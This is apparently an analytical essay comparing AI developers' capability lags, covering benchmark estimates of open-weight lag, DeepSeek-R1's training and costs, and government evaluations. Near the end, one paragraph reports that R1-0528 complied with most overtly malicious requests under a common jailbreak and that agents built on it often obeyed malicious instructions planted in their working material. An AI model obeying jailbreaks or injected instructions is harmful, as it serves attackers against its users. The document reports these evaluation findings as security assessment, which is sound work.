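No single model leads in science. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of how well models carry out scientific research workflows as agents, and Fable 5.2 first on a test of physics reasoning. Fable 5.2 also led in factual knowledge, while GPT-6.2 Astra led in building interactive 3D scenes and, by 79 to 75, in a preliminary robotics test.

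OpenAI had a clearer advantage in reading professional documents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on 100 long PDFs from ten fields. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets all the experts' criteria. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 33.2% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 on 26.2%. Customers who work mainly with contracts and those who work mainly with code could therefore reasonably have disagreed about which company was ahead.

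### How far Google, Meta and xAI have trailed

The September scores also show how far behind the other large American developers have been. The table gives each company's backward-looking lag on the day of a release and what it would have been that day without the new model.

| Developer | Model and release date | Lag without it (months) | Lag with it (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
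| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August 2026 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 5 April 2025 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August 2026 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 17 February 2026 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 12 August 2026 | 8.0 | 6.2 |

These figures use best estimates, so each could easily be off by a month or more. For example, Grok 4.6's 90% range gives a figure between 5.3 and 8.0 months, even if the leaders' scores are exactly right.

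Meta's lag varied most. It went a year without releasing anything better than Llama 4 Maverick, and by the end of that year it was almost 19 months behind. It then made up 14 of those months with a single model. xAI was about three months behind when it released Grok 4 and again when it released Grok 4.20, but it was about six months behind by August 2026.

Google lagged in August partly because of which models it had chosen to release. Flash is its line of smaller models, and it had not yet released a larger one that beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did so on 13 October with Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI scored at 166, level with Fable 5.1. The frontier had passed that score in early September, so Google was then about five weeks behind. On Artificial Analysis's index, Google briefly led OpenAI before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, with 60 points for Gemini 4 Carbon against about 57 for OpenAI's best model.

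A company that is several months behind can still take the lead within a year. Anthropic was 5.5 months behind when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and it took the lead a little over eight months later.

### Close rivals or more frequent releases

The Decoder suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals took a long time to match, and that competition has since become much fiercer, with smaller, more frequent improvements. Models may also spend less time in first place because companies release them more often. Each small upgrade ends the company's previous model's time at the top, even if no rival is close.

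The length of a model's stay in first place is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A better measure is the time until a different company released a model at least as good, because a developer's upgrades to its own models don't affect it. For GPT-4, that time is still 352 days. For the 16 later leaders, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median is 90 days by the September scores, compared with a median stay of 48 days. Rivals did get closer, going from about a year behind to about three months, and frequent releases made the later leads look roughly half as long as they were.

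Leads varied widely around that median. Google took 103 days to match GPT-5, while no other company matched o3 for 216 days. The 216-day figure depends on a small difference in score, since Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days.

This measure has a weakness too. A follower that releases models more often will tend to match the leader sooner, even if its research is no faster. Comparing the companies' best models on fixed dates avoids most of this problem:

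| Date | Leader's best model | Best model from another company | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | 5.1 |
| 30 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 1.2 |
| 31 December 2024 | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 |
| 30 June 2025 | o3-pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 |
| 31 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 |

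On the last three dates, the nearest rival was less than two months behind, measured at the frontier's usual rate of progress. These gaps are smaller than GPT-4's, so more frequent releases are not the whole explanation. But the gaps have not shrunk steadily. The largest in the table came at the end of 2024, after OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Gaps have also opened between the dates shown, reaching four points at the end of May 2026 and five on 9 November.

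More frequent releases are certainly one factor in how long a developer stays in first place. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted on 18 November that Google was still speeding up its releases, and that its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was only a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon.

The most useful missing evidence is when each company finished training each model. OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in the week or so after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so it must have had the model almost ready. That suggests the two companies were closer in November than the five-point gap implied. With completion dates for all the leading models, researchers could tell how often the lead changed because of a real advance and how often because of when a company chose to release its model.

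## How far open-weight models have trailed since 2023

Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. Since the middle of 2024, most estimates have put their best models two to six months behind the best closed ones. The lag has varied, with no steady trend towards zero.

In one of the earliest estimates, reported by TIME in November 2024, Epoch AI put open-weight models about a year behind. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, averaged the lag over 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) tracked it on the firm's Intelligence Index. The table lists these and the other main estimates for general capability, all of which are backward-looking.

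| Published | Source | Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | Performance of the best models | Up to late 2024 | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average (headline figure: 3) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | Up to 17 June 2026 | 2.2 to 9.8 months at release; 3.4 for the latest model |
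| June 2026 | Dborin | Average of 18 measures | Up to June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Separate composite score for each of three eras | 2022 to 2026 | 8.5 months in the second era, 4.8 or 6 in the third |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of software tasks | Up to 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | May 2024 to December 2026 | 64 to 175 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |

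### From a year to a few months

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail fell from about a year in November 2024 to about three months in October 2025. Much of the fall must come from a change of method, so open-weight developers did not gain nine months in that time. The October figure is an average going back to January 2023, and it could hardly be so low if open-weight models had been a year behind through 2023 and most of 2024.

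Estimates differ on how long it took an open-weight model to match GPT-4. TIME put the gap at about 16 months, ending with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In October 2025, Epoch AI put it at 14 months, ending with DeepSeek-V2. That model scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, and Epoch AI counted a later model as a match if the difference was not statistically significant.

Epoch AI also averaged the lag over ECI levels instead of over days. For each level, it measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached it. GPT-4 scored only about six points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 14-month wait applied to only a few levels and had limited weight in the average.

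The same rule explains why Epoch AI found that the gap closed for a few weeks in 2024. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so it found no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. But its best estimate of Llama's score was 128.1, about two points below Claude's and slightly below that of GPT-4o, released 71 days before Llama. Raschka, using a different index, also puts Llama 71 days behind.

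Epoch AI describes its four-month average for early 2026 as slightly larger than the earlier one. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the earlier average has a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI averaged the later one over days. The average gap in points hardly changed, from 7 (range 0 to 14) to 8.

Missing scores can also make a current lag look too long. In October 2025, the best open-weight model that Epoch AI had scored was a May update of DeepSeek-R1. Its score of 139.6 was more than ten points below GPT-5's. Epoch AI warned that newer models would probably shrink this gap. In its May 2026 data, a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released in July 2025 scores 145.8, about four points below GPT-5. Refitting the index accounts for less than half of the change.

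### Release-day lags and task lengths

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index, which Raschka used, as an item response theory estimate of general capability, so it rests on much the same statistics as the ECI. On the day their weights became public, Raschka found that these flagship models were behind by:

- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 71 days
- **DeepSeek-R1:** 130 days
- **Kimi K3:** 95 days
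- **Kimi K3.1 Pro:** 64 days
- **Amazon Ergo:** 175 days

Meta in July 2024 and Moonshot in November 2026 were about equally close to the frontier. The best American open-weight model, however, went from 71 days behind to 175. Without the Chinese releases, the open-weight lag at the start of December 2026 would have been almost six months.

Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It fitted trends to measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long.

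In the fit, open-weight models' task length also doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That projection deserves little weight because the data are thin. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Mozilla already puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

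### Why the lag for Chinese models is longer

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. That average is twice the 3.5 months it found for open-weight models over nearly the same period, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Part of the difference is real, because a comparison by country leaves out American open-weight models, which were some of the best in 2023 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 405B matched the frontier by Epoch AI's rule, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was still more than four points below it. A comparison by country also includes closed Chinese models, but these made little difference in 2025. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max and the Qwen3 model it released in July both scored 145.3 in the data for this comparison.

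The rest comes from the calculation. For countries, Epoch AI counted a follower as level only if it was within one ECI point of the leader, which is stricter than its test for open-weight models. The two rules give very different results for the July Qwen3 model on 31 December 2025:

| Rule | Newest leading model it had matched or nearly matched | When the next leader came out | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
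| Within one point | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 April 2025 (o3) | 8.5 months |
| Not significantly worse | A model from before GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 4.8 months |

Qwen3 scored 1.5 points less than o3, so it failed the one-point rule. Its margin of error was wide enough for a statistical tie with o3, but not with GPT-5. The lag is therefore five months if a statistical tie counts as catching up, and more than eight months under the one-point rule.

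If Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.7-Max, Chinese models could catch up with American ones while open-weight models fall behind.

### Does each era's lead last half as long?

SemiAnalysis argues against drawing one long trend line, because benchmarks go out of date. It divides the history of language models into three eras and chooses new benchmarks for each. It then asks how long open-weight developers took to match each era's first important closed model.

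| Era | Benchmarks include | Closed model | Open-weight match | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling (2022–2024) | School mathematics, short programs, trivia | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning (2024–2025) | Competition mathematics, expert-level questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (from 2025) | Software engineering, web research, work in a computer terminal | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
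| Agentic (from 2025) | The same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to software developers. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, using the software and hardware people would have used when each open-weight model came out, and weighted the benchmarks equally. In the early-scaling era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 out of 100 and Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near it, scored 39.9. The initial gap in the reasoning era was 12.1 points. SemiAnalysis concludes that open-weight developers have taken half as long to catch up in each new era and calls the pattern "remarkably consistent".

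Three eras are too few to establish a downward trend, since three unrelated numbers will be in descending order by chance one time in six. SemiAnalysis also chose the eras, models and benchmarks with hindsight, and it acknowledges that picking the best model at a given time is subjective.

The pattern also depends on which models are used to measure it. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts do, but GPT-5.2 did better on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time falls by about 30% from the previous era, well short of half. The early-scaling figure may be too long, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, ten points above the threshold, and an earlier model could have crossed it first. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Qwen2-72B, released about six weeks before Llama, was already almost six points above a late-2023 version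 of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The most serious problem is the figure for the reasoning era. On the index that Raschka used, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, which means it had already matched OpenAI's first reasoning models. If open-weight models took those 130 days, or 4.3 months, to catch up in that era instead of 8.5 months, the sequence becomes 17, 4.3 and then 4.8 or 6 months, a large drop followed by a slight rise.

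Even if the halving were real, it would not mean that the lag behind the current frontier was halving. When Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, closed developers already had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on the tests for the early-scaling era, but OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models.

### Narrowing, widening or cycles

SemiAnalysis's claim that the gap widens and narrows in cycles is better supported. It says that a closed developer finds a better method and pulls ahead, and the others then work out the method and reproduce it. Mozilla also concludes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

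The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 cover most of one such cycle. Alibaba's Qwen3 model, released on 25 July 2025, scored only 1.5 points below o3, which was 100 days old. OpenAI and Google then released GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, while no open-weight model scored higher than o3 until Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. The day before that release, the lag was 9.4 months by best estimates, and the gap had grown to almost eight points. It was still almost eight points in late May. By 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla found a gap of five points in Epoch AI's data.

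The gap on the Intelligence Index moved in a similar way in 2026. At the end of April, the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In mid-June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the best open-weight model nine points behind. Mozilla put it three points behind on 1 September. Artificial Analysis rescaled the index between April and June, so only the last two figures are closely comparable.

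The lag has clearly narrowed once since 2023. Open-weight developers took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4, and no later advance in general capability has kept them behind for as long. There is little sign that the lag has continued to narrow steadily since mid-2024. Raschka's lag figures for Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3.1 Pro differ by a week, and Dborin's average over 18 measures is almost flat. Kimi K3 looked like a possible break in the pattern, but *On Kimi K3*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

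Because the frontier now moves faster, though, a four-month lag is worth almost five ECI points, compared with two before reasoning models.

### The forecast of parity by 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin plotted the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a line of best fit, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. Closed models held the top two places on the Intelligence Index in mid-November.

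Dborin used the forecast, which he did not really believe, to show how much the answer depends on the measure. He then repeated the analysis on all 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but had risen moderately on most of the others. Because the Intelligence Index gives so much weight to coding and agent tasks, the line largely followed progress in the area where open-weight developers had improved most.

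The line also started from an unusually high point. On the Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, DeepSeek-V3 beats the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and is only 3.5 months behind. A line starting at 3.5 months would have shown little decline to extend. The two estimates probably differ partly because the current Intelligence Index consists of hard recent tests, on which older models get low scores that are difficult to tell apart.

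The lag on that index may already have stopped falling by the time Dborin wrote. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April, the smallest gap on record, but GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June.

A straight line is also wrong for forecasting the lag, because extending it past zero would soon put open-weight models months ahead of every closed one. A developer that mainly reproduces other companies' methods needs time to work them out, train a model and release it. Its lag can shrink towards that length of time, but to reach zero, it would have to make some of the advances first.

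Open-weight models can still match closed models on a particular set of tests. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on its agentic composite, although its staff prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

Many people who can download an open-weight model can't run it. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as fit on an Nvidia RTX 5090, the best gaming graphics card of that year. In August 2025, Epoch AI therefore compared the frontier with only the open-weight models that fit on one RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It found that the best of these models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

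Epoch AI worked out the size limit from the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to about half a byte per parameter, a model of 40 billion parameters takes up roughly two-thirds of that, and the text it is working on needs most of the rest. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the small models and another to the frontier, and measured the average distance between them:

| Measure | Average lag |
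|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest when people judge the answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for specific benchmarks. Such tuning would make the lag in everyday use longer than most test results suggest. But the small models' LM Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

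The estimate also assumes fairly short texts of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but reasoning models were already averaging up to 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, the text takes up about half of the card's memory and leaves room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

By September 2026, users gave up more capability by running models on limited hardware than by choosing open-weight ones. Mozilla found that the best model that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that could run on one server scored ten points below. The best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader.

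## DeepSeek-R1 and what followed it

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 convinced many people that leads in AI no longer last. OpenAI had introduced a new kind of model four months earlier and kept the method private. R1 matched much of that model's performance, and DeepSeek gave it away and published a paper on how to build such a model.

### OpenAI's o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Before answering, the model wrote out a long "chain of thought", in which it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more thinking time per question.

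On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1-preview solved 45% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. A stronger version that OpenAI had not yet released solved 74%.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training data. It also showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But rivals could learn from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that more of it worked better.

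### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes the training in detail.

The starting point was V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had trained to predict text, mostly from web pages and e-books. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek first ran an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples. For each question, the training went like this:

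1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. A program checks each one, by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the code on test cases. It also checks the format.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on an answer's "advantage":

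advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Comparing answers with one another also saves computing power, because the older standard method needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward.

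Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also came to write longer chains of thought without being told to, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. **Examples:** fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought.
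2. **Reinforcement learning:** the same method as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. **More examples:** fine-tuning on about 800,000 answers. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only the model's correct answers, and the rest covered subjects such as writing and translation.
4. **More reinforcement learning:** checkable problems again, together with rewards from models that judge helpfulness and safety.

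The first stage lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and the second raised it to 74.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers to general requests, R1 scored 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. Most of the reasoning ability therefore came from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and the later stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use.

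DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 800,000 answers. According to DeepSeek (2025), the two largest performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini.

### Between one month and eight behind

Raschka found that R1 lagged by 130 days, or 4.3 months, exactly the same lag as on several threshold clocks for single benchmarks. These measurements all start from the release of o1-preview, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

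DeepSeek itself compared R1 with a later version of o1, dated 17 December 2024. The table gives the companies' own scores.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 (17 December) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (competition programming) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

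In mathematics, R1 matched a model released only 34 days earlier. In science and general knowledge, it scored slightly below o1-preview, which was released 130 days earlier, so the lag there was more than 130 days. The differences are small, and the companies did not run the tests in identical ways. SemiAnalysis gives a longer lag of 8.5 months for this era because it measures to R1's May update.

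Release dates also don't show when each company first had a working model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, describes how DeepSeek used an early R1 model to improve the chat version of V3, so DeepSeek must have had a reasoning model before the end of 2024. OpenAI had also built o1-preview some time before releasing it.

### What the $6 million paid for

Much of the public reaction concerned R1's cost, which people often gave as about $6 million. That figure is for one training run of V3, the model R1 was built on.

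| Item | Amount | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run of V3 | $5.576 million | 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 | Earlier research and test runs |
| Further training that produced R1 | $294,000 | R1-Zero, the making of examples, and R1 | V3 itself, and trials on a smaller model |
| DeepSeek's reported stock of chips | About $1 billion | 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation | Staff and running costs |

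DeepSeek published the V3 figure in December 2024 and the R1 figure in a later version of the R1 paper. The V3 figure seems credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size and training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

The $1 billion figure is much less certain. Amodei gave it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he wrote the week after R1's release, and he cautioned that the report of 50,000 chips might be wrong. If it was right, training V3 used 2,048 chips, about 4% of DeepSeek's stock, for less than two months, leaving the rest available for experiments and for serving users. The three amounts can't be added, since two are notional rents and one is a purchase price. But a rival repeating DeepSeek's work from the beginning would have needed far more than $6 million.

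VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* put the price charged to customers for o1 at $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times the $2.19 for R1. Some of that difference may reflect OpenAI's profit margin, because it had almost no competition in reasoning models when it set o1's price.

### The fall in technology shares

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than double the previous record for a one-day loss in US stock-market history, The Edge Singapore reported. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 almost 3%.

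Investors seem to have reasoned that if DeepSeek could train such a good model for $6 million, AI developers would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. But the cost figure had already been public for a month. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its full chain of thought, which o1 did not. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because developers had always used their efficiency gains to train better models. SemiAnalysis found that investment in AI companies quickly recovered.

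### Two readings of R1

Many people concluded that leads in AI would no longer last. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an agency report from the day of the crash, presented R1 as a cheap model that could threaten American dominance. OpenAI had more money and chips than DeepSeek and had kept its method private, but its advantage in reasoning lasted only about four months. By this argument, the next follower would need even less time because DeepSeek had published its method.

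Amodei disagreed. He thought V3 was a real engineering achievement, but one on the expected curve of falling costs. His argument, which compares V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year.
2. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less.
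3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount equal to roughly another factor of two in cost.
4. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost about $45 million, eight times V3's $5.6 million, then V3's cost matched the trend. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted.

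The weak point is the fourfold rate, which Amodei described as a guess. His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68 times a year, though it covered only better algorithms and he believed progress had sped up since. At that older rate, V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, well above what that rate predicts. Amodei also had a stake in the answer, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay defended US export controls on chips.

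DeepSeek looks better in a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Llama needed 30.84 million chip-hours, on superior chips, for comparable or worse performance. V3 came out five months later and used one-eleventh as many, whereas a fourfold annual decline would predict a reduction by a factor of only 1.8. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which takes a lot of computation. V3 may have been a big advance on other open-weight models but ordinary by the leading laboratories' private standards.

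Amodei said V3 performed close to the level of American models 7 to 10 months older, based on their training dates. V3 was released about six months after Sonnet.

He thought R1 was less impressive than V3, since it essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1. Companies were still spending very little on reinforcement learning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any developer with a strong base model could make similar gains. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as the leaders began spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

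### Testing the readings against 2025

DeepSeek improved R1 quickly. The first version could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had given it little reinforcement learning in software engineering because checking each answer took too long. The May 2025 update, R1-0528, added tool use. *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* judged that it approached OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released within about the previous two months. That was probably generous, because the update scored about seven points below o3 on the ECI, a gap equal to six months of progress.

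CAISI tested R1, the May update and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 against four American models in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the scores side by side.

| Benchmark (% solved) | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
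| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 |

R1 was almost level with GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, but it was 14 points behind in graduate-level science and more than 30 points behind on the other three tests. DeepSeek reported a score of 49.2% for R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, nearly twice CAISI's figure. DeepSeek used software that leads the model through a fixed series of steps, while CAISI ran R1 as an agent that had to choose its own steps. R1's difficulty with tools probably explains much of the difference.

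NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The scores support this for cybersecurity but not for general knowledge. CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the lag as a length of time, but this one does not.

The evaluation supports Amodei's prediction that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings. Eight months after he made it, an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

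CAISI also found that R1-0528 was less secure than the American models. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so these results don't reflect any filters in DeepSeek's own service.

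Many people downloaded R1. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. In its first month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, R1 had ten times as many downloads as Kimi K2 Thinking later had, but less than half as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Far fewer people seem to have used R1 for paid work. SemiAnalysis claims that "no one" used it for anything economically valuable, which must be an exaggeration, and gives no usage figures. But limited use is plausible, because R1 scored low on software engineering and Anthropic's revenue was growing fastest from coding agents. SemiAnalysis considers Kimi K3, released in July 2026, capable of much of that work.

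The belief that leads no longer last was partly right. DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview much faster than anyone had caught up with GPT-4, but the leading companies kept improving their models. A year after R1's release, the best open-weight model was more than nine months behind the frontier.

But Amodei's crossover point has lasted longer than he expected. By November 2025, CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies building models at the open-weight frontier. Kimi K3 came out a year and a half after R1, when the leaders were spending far more on reinforcement learning. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind, five weeks closer than R1.

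## Why different tests give different lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. In the company's own tests, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both roughly two months old. A week later, CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Other estimates of the open-weight lag from that spring and summer range from under two months to ten. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks, and some of the rest comes from how testers run the models and convert the scores into a lag.

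### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks use unpublished questions: ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, one of the two models it had matched on DeepSeek's tests.

| Benchmark | Field | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
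|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | −16 |
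| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 |

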